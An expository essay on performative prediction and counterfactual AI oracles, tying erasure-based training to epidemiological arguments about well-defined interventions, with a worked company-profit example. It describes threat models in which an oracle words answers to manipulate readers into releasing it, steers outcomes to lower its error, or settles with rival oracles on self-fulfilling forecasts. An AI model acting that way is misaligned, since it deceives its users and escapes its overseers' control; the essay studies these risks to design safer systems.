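# Well-Defined Interventions and AI Forecasts That Are Not Delivered

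## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and the proposal to leave them unread

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so change the outcome. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. The effect is mostly a source of error for a traffic service or a bank. Some AI safety researchers worry about it because a system rewarded for accurate forecasts can also earn that reward by wording a forecast so that people make it come true. One remedy they propose is to train the system to forecast what would happen if its forecast never reached anyone.

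That remedy relies on asking what would have happened if the forecast had not been delivered. Epidemiologists have long disagreed about whether such "what if" questions have an answer before somebody says how the difference comes about.

### Forecasts that move their target

If a traffic service tells drivers that a certain road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this example of a self-negating forecast in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Such effects are certainly common, but a more recent survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026),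 probably overstates this by claiming that they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, since a prediction that nobody acts on changes nothing.

Economists met the problem long before machine learning did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that upset it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a way round him. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in compact form. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and write

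y = R(ŷ),

where R, the response function, gives the outcome that follows each published forecast. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ), and the name for it is a *fixed point*. On the road, let ŷ be the share of capacity that the service expects drivers to fill. If it announces 0, drivers pour in, and R(0) might be 0.8. If it announces 1, they stay away, and R(1) might be 0.3. Provided R has no jumps, its curve begins above the line y = ŷ and ends below it, so it has to cross that line somewhere. At the crossing, drivers read the forecast, react to it, and produce the traffic that the service announced.

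Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. The idea of a withheld forecast, one that by whatever means does not reach its readers, comes from their private prediction. The function R is undefined for a withheld forecast because its input must be a published number between 0 and 1.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that when outcomes fall within a bounded range, a forecaster can always find and publish something close to a fixed point. An efficient procedure finds forecasts that are calibrated against the outcomes they help to cause, even where the response to the forecast is discontinuous. (A forecaster is calibrated if, of the cases given a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent happen.) Calibration after publication is a weak standard, though,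 because Perdomo also constructed a case in which the forecasts pass every calibration test but explain none of the variation in outcomes and have an error at least as large as any rival rule would have had.

A worse difficulty for safety is that a forecaster can reduce its error by changing the outcome it forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the world as it stands, from *steering*, which moves the world to a state that is easier to predict. A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates steering with a coin that has some bias of its own, to which the published forecast adds. Suppose the coin's own bias puts the chance of heads at 70 per cent, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds a tenth of a point to the true chance. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the true chance, is then about 72.2 per cent. But a forecaster whose only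 aim is the smallest squared error should announce 75 per cent. This raises the true chance to only 72.5 per cent, so the forecast is exaggerated, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and that gain slightly outweighs the error added by exaggerating.

### Potential outcomes, consistency and do(X = x)

To ask what would happen without the forecast, one needs a way to write down outcomes that did not occur. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, begin with a patient, Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Imagine knowing, by divine revelation, that he would have lived without it. Write A for the treatment (1 for a transplant, 0 for none) and Y for the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The *potential outcome*

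Y(a)

is the outcome a case would have under treatment a, whether or not it received a. Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, and since these differ, the transplant had a causal effect on him. Nobody ever observes both. The link between potential outcomes and data is a condition called *consistency*:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a).

Zeus received the transplant, so the death his doctors observed is his Y(1).

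This assumes that the label "a" stands for one thing. In *Causal assumptions*, an introductory chapter on causal methods, the treatment is a patient's weight and the outcome is the risk of a heart attack. A weight-loss drug and an exercise regime can bring a patient to the same weight but leave the patient with different risks. They are different *versions of the treatment*, ways of bringing about what the records show as the same thing, so "the risk at that weight" may not be a single number. Epidemiologists who press this point ask for a *well-defined intervention*, one described precisely enough that the remaining differences in how people carry it out do not affect the outcome.

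The other notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in a review also titled *Causal Inference*, explain it with a job-training programme. One equation in their model determines who enrols, from background factors such as education and motivation. A second determines who finds work, from those same factors and from enrolment. Writing

do(A = a)

means deleting the enrolment equation, putting A = a in its place, and leaving the model's other equations as they were. The result describes a world in which somebody assigns people to the programme. It can differ a good deal from the record of people who chose to enrol, because they may have been better motivated from the start.

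### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke applied this sort of reasoning to AI in their paper *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An *oracle* is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions, but people read its answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, release brings the maximum reward, and the oracle is clever enough to find that answer. An oracle that maximises reward will then give it. Switching the oracle off and destroying every answer unread would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also any reason to give useful answers.

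So they destroy only a few. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides, with some small probability, whether an event E takes place, the *erasure*. If E happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If E does not happen, the oracle's episode ends at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Let F be the quantity in question (a company's share price in three months, say), o the oracle's answer, S a scoring rule, and I_E a marker equal to 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

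R = I_E · S(F, o),

where R now stands for reward. This design is the *counterfactual oracle*.

The best answer follows in a few steps. Published answers contribute nothing to the reward, so the expected reward is the probability of E times the expected score given E. The oracle cannot affect that probability, which leaves only the score to maximise. Let the score be minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Writing 𝔼 for expectation, its expected value given E splits into two parts:

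−Var(F | E) − (𝔼(F | E) − o)².

The first part is the unpredictability of the outcome, and the second is the answer's distance from the average outcome. If people had read the answer, both parts could depend on o, and the oracle could profit by making the outcome more predictable, as the forecaster did with the coin. Under erasure nobody has read o, so neither the average nor the variance of F can respond to it. The only thing left to do is set

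o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the same holds for every *proper scoring rule*, which is any rule whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expectation. The answer that would get the oracle released is now worthless to it, because that answer works only on a reader, and by the time there is a reader the reward is already zero.

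The argument holds only if the automated scorer cannot be manipulated, each episode is independent of the others, and the question is specific enough for a machine to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work elicits useful information only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. The answer therefore depends on what people do in the erased episodes, which is also why the two researchers forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

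Unlike in most causal studies, conditioning on erasure here gives the same result as setting it, because a random draw decides which answers to erase and the erased episodes are therefore a fair sample. In the notation of the previous section, 𝔼(F | E) equals 𝔼(F | do(erasure)). By consistency, every outcome that the scorer records after an erasure is a potential outcome under erasure, so the oracle trains on direct observations of the quantity it has to forecast. Despite its name, the question it answers is not strictly counterfactual in the vocabulary of Wang and colleagues, who reserve that word for questions asked in the light of what actually occurred. In their example, someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip, you say heads, and you lose. Heads and tails were equally good guesses before the flip, but given that you lost, tails would have won you the money. The oracle's answer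 is an expectation formed before anyone knows how the draw or the future turned out.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a good reason to want a forecast of a world without the forecast. People who ask about future dangers hope to prevent them, which would make the forecast false. An oracle whose reward depends on published answers has no incentive to issue a warning that people will heed, because the warning would then prove wrong. The counterfactual oracle can issue such a warning without lowering its score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the reward, which removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies.

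Later discussion made the method look more ordinary. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a sequence predictor could serve the same purpose without a reward function. Dai (2019) stated an equivalence in the title of a post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. If Dai is right, the unusual part is the choice of training data, and the forecasts depend on what happens in the world during the episodes that supply it.

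### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict each company's profit. If the forecast is erased, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If it is published, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased.

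The network's squared error fell to zero on those episodes but not on published ones, and more training would not have helped. When people read the forecasts of a network that has learned the undisturbed profits perfectly, each forecast falls short of the actual profit by 30 per cent of the undisturbed figure. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally, the mean squared error is about 19.

Company 20 has an undisturbed profit of 6. The counterfactual oracle's answer is therefore 6, and when people read it the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The same rule fills in the other cases:

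| What investors receive | Profit of company 20 | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the oracle's answer of 6 is erased) | 6 | 0 |
| A forecast of 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| A forecast of 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A forecast of 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| A forecast of 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle rewarded on its published forecasts would do best by answering 10.5, three quarters above the undisturbed profit. A forecaster with no capacity for steering would drift to the same value by publishing 6, observing 7.8, publishing 7.8, observing 8.88, and so on, with each round closing 40 per cent of the remaining gap. This is the retraining loop that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, and it converges to the fixed point. The table also shows that publishing no forecast is different from forecasting zero. Announcing a profit of 0 lowers the actual profit to 4.2, while announcing 3 is wrong because the profit stays at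 6, the same as with no forecast.

The simulation makes the distinction between 6 and 10.5 concrete, but it is weak evidence for safety. A small network that fits erased data cannot search for a manipulative answer, so the experiment did not test the incentive argument. Training on erased episodes also does not determine which rule the network has learned. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on how such systems generalise, starts from the fact that many policies can fit the training set equally well, and distinguishes factual oracles, which predict the real world, from counterfactual ones. "Predict what will happen" and "predict what would happen after an erasure" both give 6 for company 20 whenever the answer is erased. The two rules differ only when somebody reads the answer, and those episodes provide no feedback.

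A more basic limit is that the programmers supplied the profit of 6 in the first row of the table. They wrote in one number per company, for a single state called erasure. Outside a simulation nobody supplies that number, and people can fail to receive a forecast in more than one way. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper contains two. Besides the answer that the system erases, there is the blank answer, which they use in analysing a second design, an oracle restricted to a short list of safe replies that people always read. They define a class of questions for which the best answer, judged as if the oracle had returned a blank, remains the best once people know it, and they take it that the two designs would agree on such questions. This treats a blank that people receive as equivalent to an answer that a machine has destroyed, which is not obviously right for company 20. Investors who were expecting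 a forecast might sell when they receive a blank page, but do nothing if they knew that a random draw had erased the answer. If nobody had ever put the question to an oracle, investors would not have been expecting a forecast at all. The forecast is undelivered in all three cases, so "the forecast was not delivered" may not pick out one outcome.

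## Ways to withhold an answer and the outcome under each

Researchers who propose undelivered forecasts describe the missing delivery in several ways and tend to treat them as interchangeable. For example, an erasure destroys the answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the company simulation by referring to the profit a company would have made "had the Oracle said nothing". A destroyed answer and a silent oracle lead to the same profit only if investors cannot tell them apart or do not care which occurred.

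Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are even less precise about how an answer is withheld. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that would estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data. People could ask it how likely a future event is, assuming that its output has no influence on reality. Their two examples of how this might happen are that somebody deletes the output immediately or that a "predefined mitigating action" follows. Both are meant to illustrate a single query, but the action is unspecified. It could be a correction sent to every reader or a halt in trading, and a halt in trading would affect a company's profit whatever the forecast had been. Earlier in the paper, they describe the imagined world differently, as one in which the system either does not exist or does not affect anything else.

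Bengio and colleagues require only that the imagined scenario be internally consistent. They require this because the probability of an event given a scenario is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the scenario. If the system's data rule the scenario out, the result is zero divided by zero, so any number satisfies the training objective, and a hidden goal inside the system could determine which number comes out. For the same reason, they require every query to have exactly one valid answer. But a consistent scenario can still leave the outcome open. It is consistent to imagine that somebody deleted the forecast, or that somebody published it and then retracted it, and a company's profit may differ between the two. A Bayesian system could return one number by averaging over such possibilities, though whether that average answers the question is disputed.

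The proposals differ in mechanism (what readers receive instead of the answer) and scope (how much else is withheld with it).

### What readers receive instead

Company 20 from Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation provides a numerical example of how the mechanisms differ. Its profit is 6 if undisturbed and 4.2 + 0.6p after a published forecast p. The cases below are invented to extend this example. They keep the 70 and 60 per cent rule and also assume that investors react to any number they believe is the forecast exactly as they would to a published one.

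Silent deletion is the closest match to erasure. Investors see nothing, and most never learn that anyone asked an oracle a question. Those who do know can infer nothing about the company from the silence, because a random draw deleted the answer regardless of what it said. Investors therefore act on the information they already had, and the profit is 6. Silent deletion can still vary in whether people see the question. Dai allows them to see it, but requires that nothing the oracle writes influence the outcome later used to score it. Seeing the question is harmless if it is a routine one about profits, but if it asks whether a certain bank will fail within the month, depositors could take alarm at the fact that someone had asked.

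With a public refusal, investors see a notice that the system will not give a forecast. What they infer depends on why they think it refused. Suppose they believe it withholds forecasts for the three weakest companies to avoid causing a panic. Those companies have undisturbed profits of 0, 1 and 2, so investors treat the refusal as a forecast of about 1 and sell. Company 20's profit falls to 4.2 + 0.6 = 4.8, although the refusal had nothing to do with its prospects. If the notice said that a random draw had suppressed the forecast, and investors believed it, the profit would presumably stay at 6.

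Bengio and colleagues suggest a refusal of this kind, in which a second copy of the system checks whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm, for instance by influencing an election, and withholds the answer if so. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar step, with a "noprediction" symbol that can trigger a safe fallback. The check does not change the first copy's prediction, but the situation described in the query can then differ from the real one. The system may have estimated what happens if somebody deletes its answer, while readers actually get a refusal. Refusals that depend on the answer would also be poor training data for a counterfactual oracle. The answer would help decide whether people see a refusal, so the oracle would regain some of the influence over the outcome that a random draw denies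 it.

Leaving the previous forecast on display is perhaps the easiest version to produce by accident, since a publisher who deletes a new forecast may not think to take down the old one. Investors then take last quarter's forecast to be current and act on it. If that forecast was 4, the profit is 4.2 + 2.4 = 6.6.

This version also goes wrong over time if the display always shows the last answer the oracle published. An oracle that trains on the erased episodes learns 6.6 and publishes it the next time there is no erasure. At the following erasure, the display still shows 6.6 and the profit is 8.16. The oracle then learns and publishes 8.16, and after another erasure the profit is about 9.1. The answers climb towards the fixed point of 10.5. An erased answer has no effect within its own episode, but earlier answers affect later episodes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument depends on episodes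 being independent.

An operator can also send a placeholder. Investors may treat a blank message much as they would a refusal. One simplified model of the counterfactual oracle erases the answer by overwriting it with a zero, and the simulated world reacts to that zero as it would to any other number. An oracle trained that way would learn to answer 4.2 for company 20 instead of 6. A random number isn't neutral either. If the operator draws it evenly from between 0 and 12, it averages 6, and investors who mistake it for a real forecast produce an average profit of 7.8, with individual results from 4.2 to 11.4. Investors who know the number is random would ignore it.

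In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes argue for a more deliberate placeholder. They suggest that many of the difficulties with removing an oracle arise because its users will look for another system to answer them. They would replace it with a much simpler system that returns a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then forecasts a world in which people receive those probabilities instead of its own. Readers get an answer in the usual form and have less reason to go elsewhere, so the imagined world stays close to the actual one. The drawback is that somebody has to pick the probabilities. In the company example, every extra point in the substitute forecast adds 0.6 to the profit and therefore to the oracle's correct answer. Rubi and Johannes see a danger in giving the oracle any control over the choice of probabilities.

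Finally, a second oracle of equal standing may publish a forecast. If it publishes 6, investors treat that as the forecast and don't need to infer anything from the first oracle's silence. The profit is then 7.8.

| How company 20's forecast goes missing | What investors see | Forecast they act on | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes it silently | Nothing | None | 6 |
| The old forecast stays on display | Last quarter's figure | 4 | 6.6 |
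| The system refuses publicly | A notice of refusal | 1, by inference | 4.8 |
| A second oracle answers | The second oracle's figure | 6 | 7.8 |

Publishing the oracle's own answer of 6 would also lead to a profit of 7.8. Compared with withholding, the effect of publishing is 1.8 if the alternative is silent deletion, 1.2 if it is the old forecast, 3 if it is a refusal that investors misread, and zero if a second oracle would have published the same figure. None of these numbers is evidence about real investors. The first comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, and the other three depend on invented forecasts of 4, 1 and 6. The example does show that, even under a rule as simple as theirs, the effect of publishing depends on how the answer would otherwise be withheld.

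In every row, the profit is the same whatever the first oracle wrote, provided that its answer did not trigger the refusal. An oracle trained on any one of the four versions would therefore gain nothing within an episode by wording its answer to influence investors. But it would learn to answer 6, 6.6, 4.8 or 7.8, depending on which version its operators used. The phrase "no influence on reality" in Bengio and colleagues' query describes all four versions equally well if it refers to the influence of what the system wrote.

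### One answer, one system or every system

Suppose everyone agrees on silent deletion. Somebody still has to decide how much to delete. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow an operator to put m questions under a single erasure, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)),

so that all the answers vanish together or reach people together. This is useful when the questions are related. If an oracle forecast both the sales and the profit of company 20 and only the profit forecast vanished, investors could work out much of the missing number from the sales. Rubi and Johannes describe the general problem. Answers to different questions can be logically connected, so information about a hidden forecast can leak out through other forecasts and contaminate the outcomes used for training. They think this is likely in practice, because operators will want an answer to every question and will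 ask again in other words when one fails to arrive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again for this reason. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of a second oracle's answer to the same question. The first oracle's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected outcome given that its own answer is erased. People want to know 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if they had read neither answer.

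The company example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that after every erasure the operators put the question about company 20 to a second oracle, whose answer they erase one time in ten, and that there is no third. The second oracle learns from cases in which both answers are missing, so its answer is 6. Nine times in ten investors read that 6 and the profit is 7.8. Otherwise they have no answer to read and the profit is 6. The average profit is 7.62, so the first oracle learns to give that answer. It correctly forecasts a world in which its own answer is missing, but in that world people usually have an equivalent answer from another source.

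Operators can avoid asking twice, but they cannot stop a rival company from running its own oracle. A reader commenting on Dai's post based an objection on this. If several groups adopt the counterfactual design without coordinating their random draws, each oracle's answer is withheld in its own training episodes, but the other oracles' answers usually are not. The oracles then learn from one another, and the reader expected them to end up making manipulative predictions, but admitted having no detailed model of how.

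Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle answers as though nobody will see its own forecast, but takes into account that people will see the other's. A forecast is a fixed point if it remains correct when people react to it. If one oracle's forecast is not a fixed point, the other will forecast the result of people reading it, and the first will then adjust in turn. The forecasts can settle only when both are fixed points.

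For company 20 the settling point is easy to calculate. Let ε be the chance of an erasure, drawn separately for two identical oracles, and let a be the answer that both give once they have finished learning. When one oracle's answer is erased, there is a chance ε that the other's is missing too, in which case the profit is 6. Otherwise investors read a, and the profit is 4.2 + 0.6a. So

a = 6ε + (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6a).

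With ε at one in ten, a is about 9.5. With ε at one in a hundred, it is about 10.4, very close to the fixed point of 10.5. Operators will want to make erasures rarer because an erased answer is of no use to them, but doing so makes the problem worse.

This hardly seems like manipulation in the company example. Neither oracle gains anything by steering investors, because nobody reads its answer in the episodes that count, and the pair can reach only one fixed point. The stock market gives more reason to worry. Rubi and Johannes point out that if people trust an oracle enough, they will buy when it forecasts a rise in prices and sell when it forecasts a fall, so either forecast may come true. Two oracles that adjust to each other could then settle on a fall that no person chose. This failure is less alarming than an oracle that plans its own release, but it brings back the self-fulfilling forecasts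 that erasure was supposed to prevent.

The reader's comment also hints at a remedy, in which the groups use the same random draw. If E₁ and E₂ always happen together, each oracle trains only on cases in which both answers are missing, and both learn to answer 6. Rival companies would have to agree on the draw and on which of their questions count as the same. The remedy would not deal with a forecaster who has never heard of the agreement.

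Switching off the whole system for everyone is a still larger change. Readers see an outage, may infer that something has gone wrong at the company that runs the system, and may turn to its competitors. They also lose the forecasts for all the other companies. That loss could not affect company 20's profit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, where each company's profit depends only on its own forecast. But real investors have limited money, so if they receive forecasts for 25 companies and none for company 20, they may move money from company 20 into the others. An outage gives them no such reason to move it. Company 20's profit could therefore differ between the two cases, even though its forecast is missing in both.

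In the last candidate, nobody ever built the system. This is one reading of the scenario in which the Scientist AI "does not exist". It differs from an outage because people have never come to rely on the system and get no notice to interpret. Rubi and Johannes doubt that this solves the problem, because people in that world would still want answers and would have an incentive to build their own oracle. Their argument applies even when only one oracle exists in reality. A question's importance is evidence that people want to ask an oracle about it. If the oracle assumes that it does not exist, it should expect them to build another, which will also assume that it does not exist, and so on. For company 20, the successive answers would climb from 6 towards 10.5 by the same steps as in the retraining loop.

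Breaking the chain requires imagining a world in which nobody can build any oracle. Whether a question about such a world has an answer at all is also disputed. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only this version avoids fixed points, though a shared draw would also avoid them if every forecaster took part. Their version is also the least informative. They suggest that people in a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on how to make AI safe, but would not produce good policies for delaying very powerful AI, because they would not need any. A commenter on their essay proposed a milder alternative in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, so building a second one would be pointless. Another replied that people who got no answer from the first oracle would simply build one that works, but under the proposal the new oracle would be unreadable too.

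Training data become harder to find as the scope of the withholding widens. An operator can erase one answer or a batch of them at random, and a company could in principle shut down its whole system on randomly chosen days. But no one can randomly assign a question to a world where oracles are impossible, and Rubi and Johannes say that they do not know how to train a system to forecast what would happen in one. They also find it hard to say what such a world would exclude. Plenty of existing software makes predictions, and some of it has helped to cause the events it predicted, such as the sudden stock market falls known as flash crashes. People have also inflated asset bubbles without technical help. Any definition will probably exclude some harmless programs and allow some forecasters that can still affect the outcome.

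## The view that the intervention must be specified first

Some epidemiologists would not give company 20's profit "without the forecast" until someone specified how the forecast came not to be delivered. In their view, the profits of 6, 6.6, 4.8 and 7.8 are potential outcomes under four different treatments, and "without the forecast" does not specify which treatment is meant. They developed this view in debates about body weight.

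### The effect of obesity

Many observational studies, in which researchers record how people live without assigning them to anything, have estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies do not state which interventions on body mass index they compare. (The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and the traditional threshold for obesity is 30.)

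The argument starts from three imaginary trials, which Jones (2024) recounts for a reading group in *Paper 1*. Each trial randomly assigns people either to a programme or to carry on as usual. The programme is compulsory exercise in the first trial, a diet in the second and both in the third. All three programmes lower body mass index and mortality, but mortality differs between them. A government could adopt the programme that saves the most lives, but it still would not know "the effect of obesity", because each trial measured the effect of a programme. An analyst then uses population records to compare the death rates of obese people and others, adjusts for lifestyle, and reports a single figure for the effect of obesity, which the three trials could not provide.

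Hernán and Taubman think this figure relies on an intervention nobody has described. The records do not show how each person reached their weight. Y(25, exercise) is whether a given person dies after exercise has brought their body mass index to 25, and Y(25, diet) is whether they die after a diet has done so. If the two differ, Y(25) has no single value, and the consistency condition "if A = 25, then Y = Y(25)" cannot hold. As Jones explains, the analyst can still get a single number in two ways. One is to assume that every method of changing body mass index has the same effect on mortality. This is *treatment-variation irrelevance*, and for weight it is probably false. The other is to imagine a programme that changes people's diet, exercise and other habits until they match those of people who are not obese, which is unlikely to be feasible.

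In a variant by Hernán and Robins, Zeus gains the same 20 kilograms in two parallel universes, by exercising less in one and eating more in the other. He dies of a heart attack before 50 only in the first. A weight-loss pill does not raise this problem, since "taking the pill" describes something a person does.

The vagueness also makes two other conditions for causal inference harder to meet. *Exchangeability* holds if the people who received a treatment and those who did not would have fared alike under the same treatment, after adjustment for measured differences. *Positivity* holds if every kind of person in the study had some chance of receiving each treatment. An analyst who does not know which intervention the figure represents cannot tell which differences to adjust for, because the reasons people exercise differ from the reasons they diet. Adjusting for everything that might influence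 weight or death splits the data into smaller and smaller groups, and some will contain only obese people or none. Hernán and Taubman therefore conclude that the studies have no well-defined effect to estimate, and that even an ill-defined one would be hard to estimate from them.

The counterfactual oracle's random draw satisfies both conditions. Positivity fails completely, though, for a world in which oracles are impossible.

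Hernán and Taubman advised researchers to study diet and exercise instead of obesity itself if they want to inform policy. Pearl replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that obesity has an effect of its own, whatever side effects the methods of changing it may have.

### Refining a question about water

Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, argued that questions about drinking water, an ordinary action, can be just as vague as questions about obesity, a state that people can reach by many routes. His example is the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which the physician John Snow inferred that drinking water was killing people. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, traces the question's successive refinements.

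"Does drinking water kill?" has no clear answer, because everybody drinks water and some kinds and quantities are deadly. The first refinement limits the question to fresh water, which excludes seawater. The second limits the amount to a swig, which excludes quantities large enough to harm anyone. The third specifies the source, the pump in Broad Street. The fourth specifies the dates, 31 August to 10 September, because a swig from the same pump a year earlier might have been harmless.

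The question still lacks a comparison. A Londoner who avoided the Broad Street pump by drinking nothing would also have died, so the next refinement compares the swig with drinking only from other pumps. The last refinement specifies that nobody begins rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts, because cholera kills by dehydration and patients who receive fluids in time often survive.

Hernán advises continuing in this way "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The process can stop because only meaningful vagueness has to be removed. In Hernán and Robins's example, investigators studying exercise should specify its duration, frequency, intensity and type, and how people would otherwise have spent the time, perhaps rehearsing with a band or watching television. They need not specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because scientists agree that the direction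 makes no difference to health.

According to Hernán and Robins, nobody knows whether a treatment is defined well enough. Experts settle the matter by agreement, using what they know at the time, and that agreement could be mistaken. Future research might show, for example, that leaning to the right while running is harmful and leaning to the left is not.

Two trials can also follow the same protocol and give different results. In an example from Hernán and Robins, the protocol describes an operation in detail but not how to match patients with surgeons. One trial sends its high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. The other assigns surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. Both trials are randomised and have identical populations, so the difference comes from the versions of treatment that the protocol left open.

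### Vagueness as missing facts

VanderWeele, another epidemiologist at Harvard, gave a more formal account in 2018. In VanderWeele's eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, setting X to x is well-defined for an outcome Y and a population if, for each person i in it, there is a single value Yᵢ(x) such that

X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail Y = Yᵢ(x).

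If the outcome is partly a matter of chance, a single probability distribution is enough. The intervention is ambiguous if several states of the universe are compatible with X = x and lead to different outcomes. On this account, ambiguity comes from leaving out relevant facts, and adding them removes it. Hernán's refinements of the water question add such facts.

VanderWeele compares a patient's choice of pill with the temperature of a town. We can easily imagine that a patient took pill A instead of pill B and everything else stayed the same. But if the temperature had been 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have had to differ, and the outcome could depend on which of them did. Human action often makes a question clearer, but VanderWeele does not think it is necessary or sufficient for a clear question. We can fairly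 easily imagine a person with a different variant of one gene, although nobody can yet change that variant. And "took pill A" is still ambiguous if it matters whether the patient took it in the morning or the evening.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure is like the choice of pill, because the random draw comes out differently and everything before it stays the same. A world in which nobody built an oracle is like the temperature of the town, because one has to decide why nobody built one. A lack of money, a legal ban and a lack of interest would each leave investors in a different position. Phrases such as "the forecast was not delivered" are especially prone to this problem because they describe something that did not happen. McDonnell notes in *The Non-occurrence of Events* that philosophers have given little attention to what it takes for an event not to occur, although counterfactual theories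 of causation depend on it.

Whether an intervention is well-defined also depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins have doubts about obesity and heart attacks, but they see less difficulty in asking how obesity affects a job applicant's chance of an interview when the employer has seen a photograph. The employer reacts to how the applicant looks, so it may not matter how the applicant came to be obese. VanderWeele adds that a coarser outcome can reduce ambiguity, as when a researcher records only whether blood pressure is above or below 130. For company 20, all four ways of withholding the forecast lead to a profit above 4, so we can say that the profit will exceed 4 without specifying which one is used. Whether it will exceed 5 depends on how the forecast is withheld, because a public refusal that investors misread leads to a profit of 4.8.

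*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) separates two problems that Hernán and Taubman treat as one. Dong, a philosopher, counts an intervention on X as well-defined for a particular study if the effect of X on Y is reasonably determinate under conceivable *ideal interventions* and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. An ideal intervention takes control of X away from X's usual causes, influences Y only through X, and is unrelated to the other causes of Y.

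Total cholesterol does not meet Dong's first condition. It consists mainly of low-density lipoprotein, which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein, which protects against it. The same total can come from medium amounts of both or from a lot of the harmful kind and little of the protective kind. So even an ideal intervention on the total would not determine the risk of heart disease. Researchers would do better to study the two components separately.

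Dong argues that Hernán and Taubman have not shown that obesity fails in this way. Exercise lowers weight but also benefits the heart directly, so a trial of exercise mixes the effect of lower weight with a side effect. Dong calls such an intervention *ham-handed*. A researcher who knew how much exercise reduces mortality apart from its effect on weight could subtract that amount from the trial's result. If the trials of exercise and diet then agreed, the effect of obesity would be definite. Whether they would agree depends on how excess fat causes disease, which physiologists are still studying. Dong accepts that Hernán and Taubman would still be justified in calling the interventions ill-defined if the side effects cannot be removed in practice.

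By this distinction, the four profits for company 20 differ for more than one reason. Let the treatment be whether investors read the oracle's figure. Silent deletion by a random draw is close to an ideal intervention. A public refusal is ham-handed, because the notice itself makes investors suspect a weak company. Someone who knew that the notice alone lowers profit by 1.2 could add that to 4.8 and recover the 6. A second oracle creates no side effect to subtract. The profit of 7.8 is correct for a market that contains a second oracle, just as a drug may work differently in a different population, and the remedy is to state which market is meant. A world without oracles is harder to specify, because Rubi and Johannes could not say which programs count as oracles. Dong finds the same problem with race, where researchers cannot agree on what an intervention would change because they do not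 agree on what race is.

### A withholding protocol for company 20

The protocol for a heart transplant trial specifies the preparation for surgery, anaesthetic, surgical technique, care afterwards and drugs that suppress the immune system, so that every patient receives the same version of the treatment. Operators of an oracle could write a similar *withholding protocol*. It would have to specify who is denied the answer, what they see instead, what they know about the withholding, which other forecasters stay active, how long the withholding lasts and what happens afterwards.

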